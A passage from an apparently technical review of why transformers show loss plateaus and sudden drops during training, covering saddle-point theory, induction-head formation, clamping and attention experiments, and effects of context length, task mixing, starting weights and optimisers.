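In the product models, all the weights are zero at the saddle. At a bigram or trigram point, part of the network already has large weights and works well, and in Varre and colleagues' main construction, only the missing part is at zero. To use an older token, the network needs a head to copy it and the second layer's query and key weights to compare it. Changing any one of these alone has no effect, so the weights in the unused part depend on each other in the same way as the product models' weights do at zero.

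The unigram solution is a special case because its gradient is exactly zero for any sequence length. All the first-layer heads are off, and the second layer's query and key matrices are zero, so the second layer averages the whole sequence. The zero gradient is consistent with the small slopes in Gibson and colleagues' formula, because the formula treats each product of matrices as a single number.

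Large weights can also slow training. If a head gives a fraction *a* of its attention to one token, the effect of a small change in that token's score is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). This is 0.25 when *a* is one half, but only about 0.01 when *a* is 99%. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the previous token therefore gets very little gradient to shift it to other tokens.

### How training arrives and leaves

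A near-zero gradient explains why training would slow down at one of these points, but not why it reaches that point rather than another. Under some extra assumptions, Varre and colleagues show that strategies that match only the token two places back, or any other subset of the recent tokens, are also near-stationary. In their random trigram data, the token two places back is as informative on average as the previous one. Yet both heads learned to use the previous token first, which the theorem doesn't explain.

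Varre and colleagues suggest that training leaves these partly correct solutions because of the curvature of the loss surface or random noise in the gradient, but they don't calculate either effect, so they can't predict how long each plateau should last. They also haven't established which of these solutions are strict saddles.

In a 2025 follow-up talk, *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Flammarion discussed the path that training takes and its connection with saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The abstract describes an analysis of how induction heads form in a simplified two-layer transformer but does not give the results.

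*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) contains theorems about such a path for a simpler task. Each token depends on three groups of earlier positions, which differ in importance. The rule is the same in every sequence, so the network can store it in its weights, and one attention layer is enough.

In their main experiment, all three heads first learned to attend to the most important group. One head then moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. The two heads in Varre and colleagues' trigram network also first attended to the same token before one switched.

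Yüksel and colleagues analysed this by replacing the task with a regression problem and treating training as gradient flow. They prove that identical heads with a slight initial bias toward the most important position all converge to that position and contribute equally, which is a saddle point. If the heads initially differ by a small amount ε, the difference grows at most exponentially, so they stay close together for at least a time proportional to ln(1/ε). This is the same kind of delay as at a strict saddle. In a transformer simplified to match the theory, heads that started exactly identical learned the first pattern and never got any further.

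The proof that one head then learns the second pattern also assumes that this head has already moved far enough in the right direction to lower the loss, and that it doesn't return to the first position. It treats the other heads as adjusting much faster than the one that leaves. The proof therefore shows where training goes after leaving the saddle, but not how long the whole plateau lasts.

The order of learning depended on how much the groups differed in strength. When each group was 1.3 or 1.5 times as strong as the next, the network learned the three patterns in separate stages. When the groups were equally strong, it learned one pattern first and the other two together. This explains why training reaches some partial solutions first when some patterns are stronger in the data, but not why both heads in the random trigram task first learned to attend to the previous token.

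## What is the network learning while the loss is flat?

The parts of a network can improve for a long time before the loss falls noticeably. In the three-factor model, each factor has reached 22% of its final value when the product is at 1%, but the loss has fallen by only 2%. If transformers learn in a similar way, measurements inside the network should show progress during the plateau, and giving the network one finished part should help it learn the rest sooner.

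### Supplying finished parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues tested the second prediction on their character task, where a two-layer transformer receives two labelled characters and has to label a third. They used a method they call clamping, which overwrites some of the network's activations (its intermediate results) at every training step with the values a perfect circuit would produce. The rest of the network trains as usual. To clamp the matching step, for example, they make a second-layer head put all its attention on the correct label. The network then only has to learn to turn that label into a prediction.

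They clamped activations because copying trained weights into a new network gave misleading results. A new network given a trained first layer learned much faster if that layer had started from the same random weights as the network's own first layer. The second layer has to find the first layer's output among the many directions of the residual stream, and the directions the first layer uses depend on its starting weights.

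For the main experiments, they studied a circuit with a single second-layer head.

| Supplied in finished form | Still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Everything else | Almost the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
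| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three sub-circuits interact: the first layer, the matching of queries to keys in the second layer, and the copying of the attended label to the output. The plateau survived when two of these were missing and disappeared when only one was, at least in the combinations they tried. (They don't report a run in which only the first layer had to learn.)

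Changing the data gave further evidence that matching and copying are separate. Adding more classes of character made matching take longer to learn but not copying, while adding more labels made copying take longer to learn and barely affected matching.

Singh and colleagues illustrate their results with a product of three learned vectors, which behaves in much the same way. Like *abc*, it has a degenerate saddle at zero. Holding one vector at its final value shortens the plateau. Holding two removes it, and the third vector learns exponentially. They prove that the saddle exists in this toy model, but they don't prove that the transformer has one.

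The scalar product model only partly matches the transformer. In the model, fixing one factor shortens the wait but hardly changes how long the rise takes, whereas in the transformer the drop itself became much shorter. This may be partly because clamping the first layer also separates two signals that normally share one vector, which makes the remaining task easier.

The number of matrices is also a poor guide to the number of factors. Copying uses the label embeddings, the value and output matrices and the final classifier, but the network learned it without a plateau. Random matrices of ordinary size probably pass on enough signal for all these components to start improving at once.

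In another test, Singh and colleagues supplied an imperfect match. When a head's attention favoured the correct label less strongly, copying improved more slowly, but still without a plateau. When the head split its attention evenly between the two labels, it didn't help with the task, and the plateau returned while the other heads learned. When all its attention went to the wrong label, the loss again fell exponentially, because the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Copying can therefore start to improve as soon as attention favours either label. The product *mc* in Reddy's simplified loss has the same symmetry, since it is unchanged when both *m* and *c* change sign.

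Clamping measures how fast a part can learn when the other parts are perfect, which may not match how it develops in ordinary training. Singh and colleagues therefore also took snapshots of a normal run and made one part perfect in each. Copying became useful earlier than the rest of the circuit, but both still improved abruptly. A progress measure can therefore change suddenly even when it tracks a part that would learn smoothly if the other parts were already perfect.

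Clamping can also have harmful side effects. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, possibly because some of those heads normally help with copying. Yüksel and colleagues warn that freezing groups of weights can hide interactions between the attention patterns and values of different heads. Still, the main clamping results held across five random starts.

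### Attention improves before the loss does

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for hidden progress during ordinary training. In their main task, the network receives 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. It has to repeat the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 if the sum is 17 or more. If the input begins 5, 14, 9, the output begins 5, 2, 6. A one-layer network with a single head of linear attention can learn this perfectly.

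The network soon got the first output right, because this only requires copying a number, but it did badly on the rest. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were identical to the next one, compared with about 6% in the correct answers. Its internal vectors at different output positions (apart from the first) also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither pattern was present at the start of training.

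Gopalani and Hu found that attention improved while the loss was flat. The share of attention that went to the numbers each output depends on rose from near zero to nearly 0.8 over the whole run, and it was clearly rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved. Reddy's labelling network showed no such early sign of improvement.

Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention controls the plateau by multiplying the attention on the useful positions by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the first step made the network learn faster, and the average similarity of its internal vectors peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau, increased repetition and kept the vectors parallel for longer.

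They also froze parts of a trained network and retrained the rest from random weights. The plateau disappeared when they froze the embeddings, query weights and key weights. It remained when they froze a feed-forward block. It also remained when they froze the embeddings and output layer but not the attention, so the trained embeddings alone did not remove it.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a similar result for facts about individuals, which a network stores in its weights. The circuits that retrieve these facts formed during the plateau. When the network was given attention patterns from after the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

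These interventions show that slow attention learning prolongs the plateau, but Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention learns slowly. An attention head near a saddle would produce these results, but so would one that learns slowly for any other reason.

### Are parallel internal vectors a cause or a symptom?

If all output positions have nearly the same internal vector, the later layers can't give them different answers, which could plausibly hold learning back. But Gopalani and Hu changed the vectors only by changing attention, so their experiments don't separate the effect of parallel vectors from that of poor attention.

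Another result suggests that parallel vectors are mostly a symptom. When the task was to repeat the first number 16 times, the vectors' average similarity rose to about 0.5 after one gradient step, yet the loss had no visible plateau. Parallel vectors help in that task because all the answers are the same.

*Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) compares backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, with a method that sends errors back through fixed random connections. On several versions of a synthetic task, the internal vectors of networks trained by backpropagation never fully collapsed, yet these networks gave a nearly constant prediction for about as long as those trained by the other method. The collapse therefore didn't determine how long the plateau lasted in these tests, though each condition had only three runs.

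Gopalani and Hu also found nearly parallel vectors in language models early in training. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity began between 0.4 and 0.65 and soon rose above 0.9. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600. The pattern therefore occurs outside toy tasks, but it is weak evidence about in-context learning, because a language model's total loss normally falls quickly at that stage and these measurements don't track induction heads.

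### What carries over to in-context learning

In the sum task, the rule and the useful positions are the same in every sequence, so the network can store them in its weights. An induction head has to find its target by content rather than position, so its attention pattern changes with each prompt.

The permutation task in the same paper is closer to in-context learning. Each prompt lists 16 items followed by a new random order, and the network must output the items in that order. During the loss plateau, a two-layer transformer copied the right items in the wrong order. The networks studied by Singh and colleagues and by Reddy similarly guessed among the labels in the prompt before they could find the correct one. In all three cases, the network learned which tokens could be answers before it learned to select the right one.

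The findings about repeated outputs apply less well to other tasks. The character and labelling tasks require a single answer, so nothing can repeat. Repetition also took a different form when Gopalani and Hu asked the network for running totals in which no number appears twice in a row. The network used only a few different numbers across the whole output.

### When good attention is useless by itself

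Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, studied a task with a much longer plateau. They trained a four-layer BERT model, a transformer that reads its input in both directions, to fill in missing entries of 7 × 7 matrices. Each matrix had rank at most 2, so its rows and columns were related closely enough for the network to work out most missing entries. About 30% of the entries were missing, and every training step used 256 new matrices. They stress that this is not in-context learning.

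For roughly 15,000 steps, the network copied the known entries and predicted zero for the missing ones. Then the loss dropped sharply. Before the drop, forcing every head to attend equally to all entries left the mean squared error on the missing entries at 0.22, the same as always predicting zero. After the drop, the same change raised the error from 0.013 to 0.22, which shows that the network had come to depend on attention.

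Gopalani and colleagues then put the finished query, key and value weights into a network from step 4,000. The error on the missing entries stayed at 0.22. Finished attention therefore didn't help until the other parts could use it, as one would expect if the parts multiply one another. This is consistent with the sum task, where finished attention removed the plateau, because the other parts continued to train there.

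They also retrained one kind of component at a time, with all the others fixed at their final values:

- Feed-forward layers and token embeddings learned with no visible plateau.
- Attention layers still had a plateau and a sudden drop, though the drop came earlier than in normal training.
- Positional embeddings, which encode where each entry sits in the matrix, had the longest plateau. Their drop came just before step 40,000, much later than when the whole network trained together.

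The attention result is consistent with the product model. A single missing factor learns without delay in that model, but the attention layers contain many matrices that multiply one another, and all of them started from random weights. The delay for positional embeddings is harder to explain. These embeddings affect both queries and keys, which would make their early signal weak, and they also have to fit attention layers that can no longer adapt. Singh and colleagues' experiment with mismatched first layers suggests that this second problem can slow learning considerably.

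### The softmax explanation

In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) attribute the plateau to the softmax. In their main task, each image contains two digits and two pictures of clothing. If the digits are the same, the network has to classify the clothing in the top right, and otherwise the clothing in the bottom left. It receives feedback only on its classification of the clothing. A network that classifies well but chooses a picture at random gets 40–55% of the answers right, and their vision transformers stayed at this level for many epochs (passes through the training data).

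In a network that never improved, a simple linear classifier could read each digit from the internal vectors, but not which picture the network should use. The network hadn't combined the digits to identify the right picture.

In the first layer, the gradients for the query and key weights were roughly 3 to 10 times smaller than those for the value weights. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which scales the gradient by a factor of *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of a head's attention that a token gets. This factor is small when a token gets nearly all the attention, and just as small when it gets only 1%. The digit regions received small and nearly equal shares, so the gradient for learning to attend to them was weak.

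They tested this by changing the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. A lower temperature concentrates attention. NormSoftmax, an existing method, sets the temperature automatically from the spread of the scores.

| Training method | Runs that found the solution | Average epoch of the jump in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| Gradual warm-up of the learning rate | 8 of 10 | 206 |
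| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 |
| Lower temperature | 10 of 10 | 67 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 |

The averages leave out failed runs, so they understate the improvement. NormSoftmax also increased final accuracy when Hoffmann and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to classify handwritten characters from context, though this comparison used only four random starts.

Small gradients are only part of the problem. When the digits and clothing could swap places, rescaling the gradients failed in all four runs, while NormSoftmax succeeded in three of four. Most of the gradient for the key weights came from the clothing, so rescaling mainly amplified a signal that didn't help with the digits. This fits the narrower saddle-point explanation, in which the gradient is small only in the directions that build the missing circuit. Singh and colleagues and Gopalani and Hu trained their networks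 with Adam, which already rescales each weight's step, so a small gradient alone can't fully explain their plateaus either.

Hoffmann and colleagues write that the gradients became small but never zero. With 3,000 epochs of training, all the standard networks they tried found the solution. Slow escape from a saddle and descent along a shallow slope would both produce these results.

Plateaus also occur without the softmax. Zhang and colleagues' regression models had them with linear attention, as did models trained on Gopalani and Hu's sum task. Adding the softmax made the plateau longer in the sum task, so it can account for part of the delay.

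### Why is the drop sharp?

Gopalani and colleagues object that shortening a plateau doesn't explain why the loss then falls abruptly. This is a fair criticism of any account based only on small gradients. In the single-weight model, for example, a steeper slope would speed up the whole curve without creating a sudden drop.

The objection fails for the product model because its gradients grow as the factors grow. With three factors, making the starting weights ten times larger shortens the plateau by about nine tenths but hardly changes how quickly the product then rises. An experimenter can therefore remove most of a plateau and leave the drop in loss just as sharp.

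But the softmax can create a similar effect without a product of weights. Suppose the loss is ½(1 − *a*)², where *a* is the share of attention on one useful token, and training changes only that token's score. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) then enters twice, once in the gradient for the score and once in the score's effect on *a*:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^2(1-a)^3$$

While *a* is small, it grows at a rate proportional to *a*², like each factor in the three-factor model. If *a* starts at 1%, the loss takes about 89 units of time to complete the first tenth of its fall and only 34 more to reach nine tenths. If *a* starts at 5%, these times are about 12 and 27, so most of the plateau is gone but the drop takes nearly as long. This model has no saddle at any finite score, because the gradient vanishes only as *a* approaches 0 or 1.

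A sharp drop is therefore evidence that early progress speeds up later progress, and it rules out the explanation that the gradient is merely small. It doesn't show whether the speedup comes from several parts of a circuit or from the softmax in one head. If a slow softmax were the whole explanation, the matching step in the clamping experiments should still have had a clear plateau when the first layer and copying were already finished. Its curve was instead close to exponential, which favours an explanation based on several interdependent parts. Varre and colleagues provide a more direct link to stationary points by calculating the gradient of an actual transformer at its partial solutions.

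### When attention is not the slow part

Attention isn't always the bottleneck. In *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a network labelled images of coloured 3D shapes. In each prompt, one hidden property, such as the object's colour or shape, determined the labels. The network had to work out from the examples which property mattered and then read that property from a new image.

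The researchers trained small classifiers on the network's internal vectors to test these two abilities separately. When labels were paired with properties at random in each prompt, the network got better at identifying the relevant property as its in-context accuracy rose, but its ability to read the properties of a single image fell below its starting level and stayed there. Across tasks of different difficulty, plateaus were longer where the network was worse at reading images after 50 epochs, and the relationship was roughly linear.

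Better image reading may shorten the plateau, but this correlation could also arise because a network that leaves its plateau early has more time to improve its image reading before epoch 50. Fu and colleagues therefore tried three ways of strengthening the image reading directly, and all three shortened the plateau.

This result is a problem for the claim that slow attention causes every plateau in in-context learning. It is less of a problem for the product model, in which any part that starts weak can slow learning in the others. But the product model doesn't explain why training would make the image reading worse.

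## What makes the plateau longer or shorter?

Smaller starting weights should lengthen the plateau without limit near a saddle, but only up to a fixed length on a gentle slope. A stronger early gradient shortens the plateau in both cases. Most experiments on plateau length have varied the data, so they are better evidence about where the weak gradient comes from than about whether there is a saddle.

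### Context length

An untrained attention head spreads its attention over the whole prompt, so the useful token contributes less in a longer prompt. Muşat and colleagues calculated how much this delays the formation of an induction head. Each of their prompts lists *N* pairs of random items and labels and then repeats one item, and the network must predict that item's label. Their modified transformer has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. Each head has one merged key-query matrix and no value matrix, and the network stores each layer's output in a separate block.

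The researchers prove that if every weight starts at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training changes only 19 numbers, however large the network is. The three that form the induction head have the same roles as *p*, *m* and *c* in Reddy's model. When they trained only these three, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

The result on timing needs stronger assumptions. Only the three numbers change during training, which follows gradient flow starting from exactly zero. All the items, labels and position vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the query always repeats the last item in the list. The network can't use this as a shortcut, because the position vectors are random. A number counts as having emerged once it reaches ½. The time until all three emerge is then Θ(*N*²), meaning that for large *N* it lies between two fixed multiples of *N*².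 The output weight *c* emerges first, after a time proportional to *N*, followed by *m* and then *p*.

The paper's equations show where the *N*² comes from. The output weight starts with a slope of 1/*N* and settles near 1, at which point the network predicts the average of the context. For long contexts, the other two numbers then approximately follow

$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx \frac{e^{p}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} \approx \frac{m\,e^{p}}{2N^2}$$

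One factor of *N* arises because the second layer puts only about 1/(2*N*) of its attention on the correct label. The other arises because the first layer has copied only a similar fraction of the item into that label's vector.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *p* = *m*²/2, so *m* grows at a rate proportional to $e^{m^2/2}$. In the approximation, *m* grows slowly at first, then accelerates and becomes infinite at about time 2.5*N*². In the full equations, the growth slows once attention is correct, but the loss still falls at about time 2.5*N*². With 100 pairs, *c* reaches ½ at about time 70, *p* reaches ½ at about 17,000, and the loss drops at about 25,000. Doubling the number of pairs makes the last two times about four times as long. When *p* reaches ½, the first layer still gives the right item less than 1% of its attention, so the paper's definition marks the start of the final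 acceleration, before the induction head works.

The starting point is not a saddle, because *c* has a slope there. The simulations by Muşat and colleagues agreed with the quadratic law, but they trained only the three numbers under the theorem's assumptions, so they test the mathematics and not how well it describes ordinary transformers. The effect of context length also depends on the data. The plateau grew only as *N*/ln *N* in Gibson and colleagues' Markov task, where a longer sequence also contains more earlier occurrences of the current state.

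### Sparse attention and repetition

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler case of the same problem in *The emergence of sparse attention*. Sparse attention is attention concentrated on a few tokens. Their toy model receives *T* random vectors with *d* entries each and has to apply a fixed linear transformation to the last one. It learns one attention score for each position and one weight matrix. This is not in-context learning, because the transformation never changes.

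Two numbers describe the training: *w*, the matrix's progress towards the correct transformation, and *a*, the amount by which the last token's score exceeds the others. Both start at zero. Attention can't improve until *w* has grown, and *w* grows slowly because the last token gets only 1/*T* of the attention. When *T* and *d* are large, *w* and *a* follow the same pair of equations as *m* and *p* above, with *T*√*d* in place of 2*N*².

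For *T* = 512 and *d* = 64, these equations put the sudden rise at a time of about 5,100. The power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations gives about 5,600 for the loss to fall by 80%. They also derive a formula by approximating the equations close to the starting point. In that formula, the loss falls by a fraction ε after

$$t \approx \frac{T\sqrt{d}}{2}\,\ln\bigl(2\varepsilon\,T\sqrt{d}\bigr)$$

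This has the right main factor, but it gives about 18,000 for the same example because the approximation leaves out most of the acceleration from the softmax.

Zucchet and colleagues write that training starts near an unstable fixed point. That point exists in their approximation, but the full equations for *w* and *a* have no fixed point at any finite value of *a*. The toy model therefore starts on a shallow slope of 1/(*T*√*d*), and still produces a plateau followed by a sharp drop.

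Repetition strengthens the early signal in two ways. If the relevant token appears *B* times in the prompt, an untrained head already gives it *B* times as much attention, and the plateau becomes about *B* times shorter. The other kind of repetition works across prompts. Suppose that the relevant token is the same fixed vector in a fraction *r* of the training sequences and random in the rest. The plateau is then proportional to

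$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{r^2 d+(1-r)^2}}$$

Repeating a vector shortens the plateau by more than half when *d* = 64 and *r* = 0.25. The model quickly learns to transform the repeated vector. This improves its attention, which then speeds up learning for all the other vectors.

Transformers showed the same trends as the toy model, but the effects differed in size. Zucchet and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with Adam on a version of the task where the relevant token could appear anywhere and carried a marker. Doubling the sequence length made the plateau about 1.7 times as long, compared with the 2 times predicted by the toy model. Doubling the dimension made it about 2.4 times as long, compared with a predicted 1.4.

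Zucchet and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on a task that does require in-context learning. Each prompt lists pairs of tokens and ends with the first token of one pair, and the network has to recall the second. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, close to the exponent of 2 in Muşat and colleagues' theorem. The agreement is encouraging because the theorem assumes none of the details of these networks, but it may be partly luck, since Adam changed the exponents in the simpler task. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is high because two layers have to learn sparse attention together.

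On this recall task, repetition within prompts made learning up to about four times as fast, and repetition across prompts about twice as fast. With too much repetition, the networks learned solutions that failed on prompts without repetition. For example, when the query appears several times in a prompt, a network can often succeed by choosing the most frequent partner in the list without matching anything.

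### Mixing tasks

Adding different tasks can also shorten the plateau, even though, unlike repetition, it makes the training data more varied. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained 12-layer transformers on prompts that each contained examples of one hidden function. They trained networks on every combination of six kinds of function. The table gives the average number of training steps before the network left the plateau on three of the tasks.

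| Kinds of task in training | Linear regression | Linear rule with negative outputs halved | Parity of two hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 9,700 | more than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 3,700 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 2,300 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,300 |

Each step used 64 sequences in total, so when the network trained on six tasks, each task got a sixth of the data. The network therefore needed about 110 times fewer linear regression sequences to leave the plateau than when it trained on linear regression alone.

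On the plateau, the networks' predictions depended on the kind of task a prompt came from but not on the particular function. For example, if the coefficients in linear regression averaged 1, the network predicted the sum of the inputs regardless of the examples in the prompt. Kim and colleagues propose that all the tasks share some component that is hard to learn, and that training on different tasks together makes it easier to find. To test this, they trained a network on one task until it left the plateau and then switched it to another. It usually learned the second task much faster than a new network did.

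The mixture of six tasks left the plateau after about 2,000 steps, whereas the easiest task in the table took 9,700 steps when trained alone. This suggests that the mixture's shorter plateau isn't simply due to the easiest task building the shared component for the others.

The product model doesn't predict this speedup either. Suppose *k* tasks share one factor, each has its own second factor, and gradient descent lowers their average loss. Each task's own factor then gets only 1/*k* of the gradient, and the product grows more slowly than with a single task. The speedup probably needs a shared component with many directions, so that different tasks can provide gradients for different parts of it. Kim and colleagues found such a speedup in a two-layer network whose outputs shared hidden features. The plateau was much shorter when the outputs depended on those features in different ways. This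 result resembles the one for the full-rank targets discussed earlier, which had no plateau.

The shared component doesn't seem to be an induction head, because training first on a lookup task that an induction head solves did not noticeably shorten the later plateaus. Kim and colleagues don't know what the component is. Mixing tasks doesn't always help. Adding quadratic regression to a task with strings from random automata (simple rule-based generators) shortened the plateau for the regression but not for the strings. The speedup also occurred in Mamba and Hyena, two architectures without softmax attention.

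Fu and colleagues got a similar benefit by mixing easy and hard versions of one task. In their image task, the plateau lasted longer when there were more ways to assign labels to the values of the hidden property. When half the training sequences used a single fixed assignment, the plateau almost disappeared, even though the network saw only half as many sequences of the kind used to test it. Training on the fixed assignment for the first few epochs also removed the initial plateau.

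Fu and colleagues attribute this to better reading of the images, but a fixed assignment also makes it easier to learn which property matters. Their third method separates these two effects by adding a term to the loss. Learning became much faster when the term rewarded the network for reading all six properties of an image. Rewarding it for identifying the relevant property barely helped, so image reading was probably the main bottleneck in that task. In a linear classification task without images, the extra reward made a large difference only above about 30 input dimensions, where the network represented its inputs poorly.

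Both papers found similar effects with words. In one task, the network had to work out from examples which of four words to select. Fu and colleagues shortened the plateau by rewarding the network for representing all four words. When Kim and colleagues trained on this task alone, the plateau lasted more than 180,000 steps, but only 3,200 when they added a version with two words. In a sentiment task, Fu and colleagues' mixed training did worse than ordinary training for about 30 epochs before overtaking it.

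### Starting weights

In Zhang and colleagues' linear attention models, smaller starting weights lengthened the plateau, as expected near a saddle point. Muşat and colleagues' and Zucchet and colleagues' models leave the plateau in finite time even when they start from exactly zero. Zucchet and colleagues ran their toy model five times with random starting matrices of ordinary size, and the curves closely matched the theory for a zero start.

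However, these two models leave out some of the multiplication inside an attention head. Muşat and colleagues merged the key and query matrices and removed the value matrix, while Zucchet and colleagues trained the attention scores directly. The absence of a saddle may therefore result from the simplification, as in the Markov model of Gibson and colleagues.

### The optimiser

*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) analyses a two-factor model in which Adam's updates depend only on the sign of each gradient. Such updates wouldn't shrink near a saddle, but Kim and colleagues used Adam in all their runs and still saw plateaus of tens of thousands of steps.

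Noise can explain the difference. Adam divides the average recent gradient by the typical size of recent gradients, which includes the random variation between batches. If the useful part of a gradient is 0.001 and the noise is about 0.1, the average step is about 1% of its full size. Adam can therefore compensate for gradients that are small overall, but it compensates much less for a weak signal in noisy data.

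Zucchet and colleagues compared Adam with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) by training a one-layer, one-head transformer on their regression task. Adam shortened the plateau by a factor of almost 100 on the hardest versions. Doubling the sequence length made the plateau about 2.1 times as long with SGD and 1.5 times as long with Adam. The researchers chose a single learning rate for each optimiser by hand, and the transformation was the same in every prompt, so the result may not carry over to in-context learning.

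Adam's advantage has other explanations, so it isn't evidence for a saddle. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, discusses two. Some words are far more common than others, and different blocks of weights may need different learning rates.

Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts each matrix update so that all its directions have about the same size. In a deep linear network, this should help weak modes catch up with strong ones and so shorten the later plateaus. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares Muon with SGD on small transformers that learn a task about cycles. For a one-head version, the researchers lowered SGD's learning rate because training was unstable, and this change alone affects how many steps a plateau lasts.

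None of these comparisons isolates the optimiser's effect on the in-context learning plateau. An experiment could do so by giving each optimiser the same data and starting weights and tuning its learning rate separately.

| Factor | Predicted effect on the plateau | Observed effect | Does it distinguish a saddle from a shallow gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pairs in the prompt | Longer, in proportion to *N*² in the three-number model | Longer, as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 in the recall task | No, because the early gradient weakens in both cases |
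| Repetition within a prompt | Shorter, in proportion to 1/*B* in the toy model | Up to about 4 times shorter in the recall task | No |
| Repetition across prompts | Shorter | About 2 times shorter in the recall task, with a risk of overfitting | No |
| Better reading of the inputs | Shorter if reading is the weak part | Shorter in the image and word tasks | No |
| More kinds of task | Shorter if the tasks share a component with many directions | Usually much shorter, with some exceptions | No |
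| Smaller starting weights | Longer without limit near a saddle, but levelling off on a slope | Longer in linear attention, but finite from a zero start in the two simplified models | Yes, but the answer depends on how the model multiplies its weights |
| Adam instead of SGD | Shorter in both cases, unless noise hides the signal | Almost 100 times shorter in the hardest regression tasks, with no clean test for in-context learning | No |

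## Does the explanation hold in language models?

The main studies of text-trained models since 2022 have examined when induction heads form, whether attention slows the network's learning, and whether in-context learning needs induction heads. Their results support parts of the toy models but don't show that a language model passes near a saddle. The best way to tell a saddle from a shallow slope is to shrink the starting weights, which these studies haven't tried.

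### Predicting when induction heads form

Estimates of when the change happens used to vary widely. Olsson and colleagues saw it in their small models between about 1 and 3 billion training tokens, whereas *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) found it anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, traced much of this spread to the training settings. They trained networks of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They also used six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints.

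In each model they followed the attention head that scored highest for induction on repeated random tokens. They fitted three straight segments to the score's curve and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. Across 35 models, the number of updates before that bend was roughly

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where *B* is the number of sequences in each update and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this is 573,800/(2.79 × 73.5), or about 2,800 updates and 46 million tokens. The Pythia models train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the equation gives them only about 390 updates but 820 million tokens.

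Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three random starts each:

| Sequences per update | Tokens per sequence | Updates from the equation | Average observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The equation was partly fitted to runs at these settings, so the table isn't an independent test. In cross-validation on held-out models, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in updates. Aoyama and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, but both counts contain the factor *BC*, which inflates the correlation.

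Model size made no detectable difference, but the 95% interval for a model ten times larger runs from 26% fewer updates to 33% more. This agrees with Muşat and colleagues' theorem, in which the delay depends on context length, not network size. It would also fit any explanation in which the circuit needs only two layers and the data determine the strength of its early gradient.

The effect of batch size is harder to explain with the toy models. Most of them describe gradient flow on the average loss, where the number of sequences in a batch has no effect. In the fitted equation, doubling that number cuts the number of updates by 23%. Noise could explain this. If noise dominates the gradients, Adam's average step grows with the square root of the batch size, and the number of updates should fall as $B^{-0.5}$. The fitted exponent was −0.37, or −0.47 on average when Aoyama and colleagues refitted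 the equation to the six repeated settings. They didn't compare optimisers, so the noise explanation remains a guess.

### Longer contexts and repeated pairs

Longer contexts made induction heads form after fewer updates, although they lengthened the plateau in Muşat and colleagues' model and in Zucchet and colleagues' recall task. The heads formed after fewer updates partly because a longer sequence puts more tokens into each update. But even if we hold the number of tokens per update fixed, doubling the context reduces the number of updates by about 16%, according to the equation.

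Aoyama and colleagues also note that a longer passage of natural text contains more repeated word pairs, whereas extra length in the recall task mainly adds distractors. They suggest that the benefit of more repeated pairs eventually runs out, and the difficulty of finding the right token then matters more. In the table, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates by only 11%, compared with the 35% the equation predicts. The equation may therefore fail for the much longer contexts of current models.

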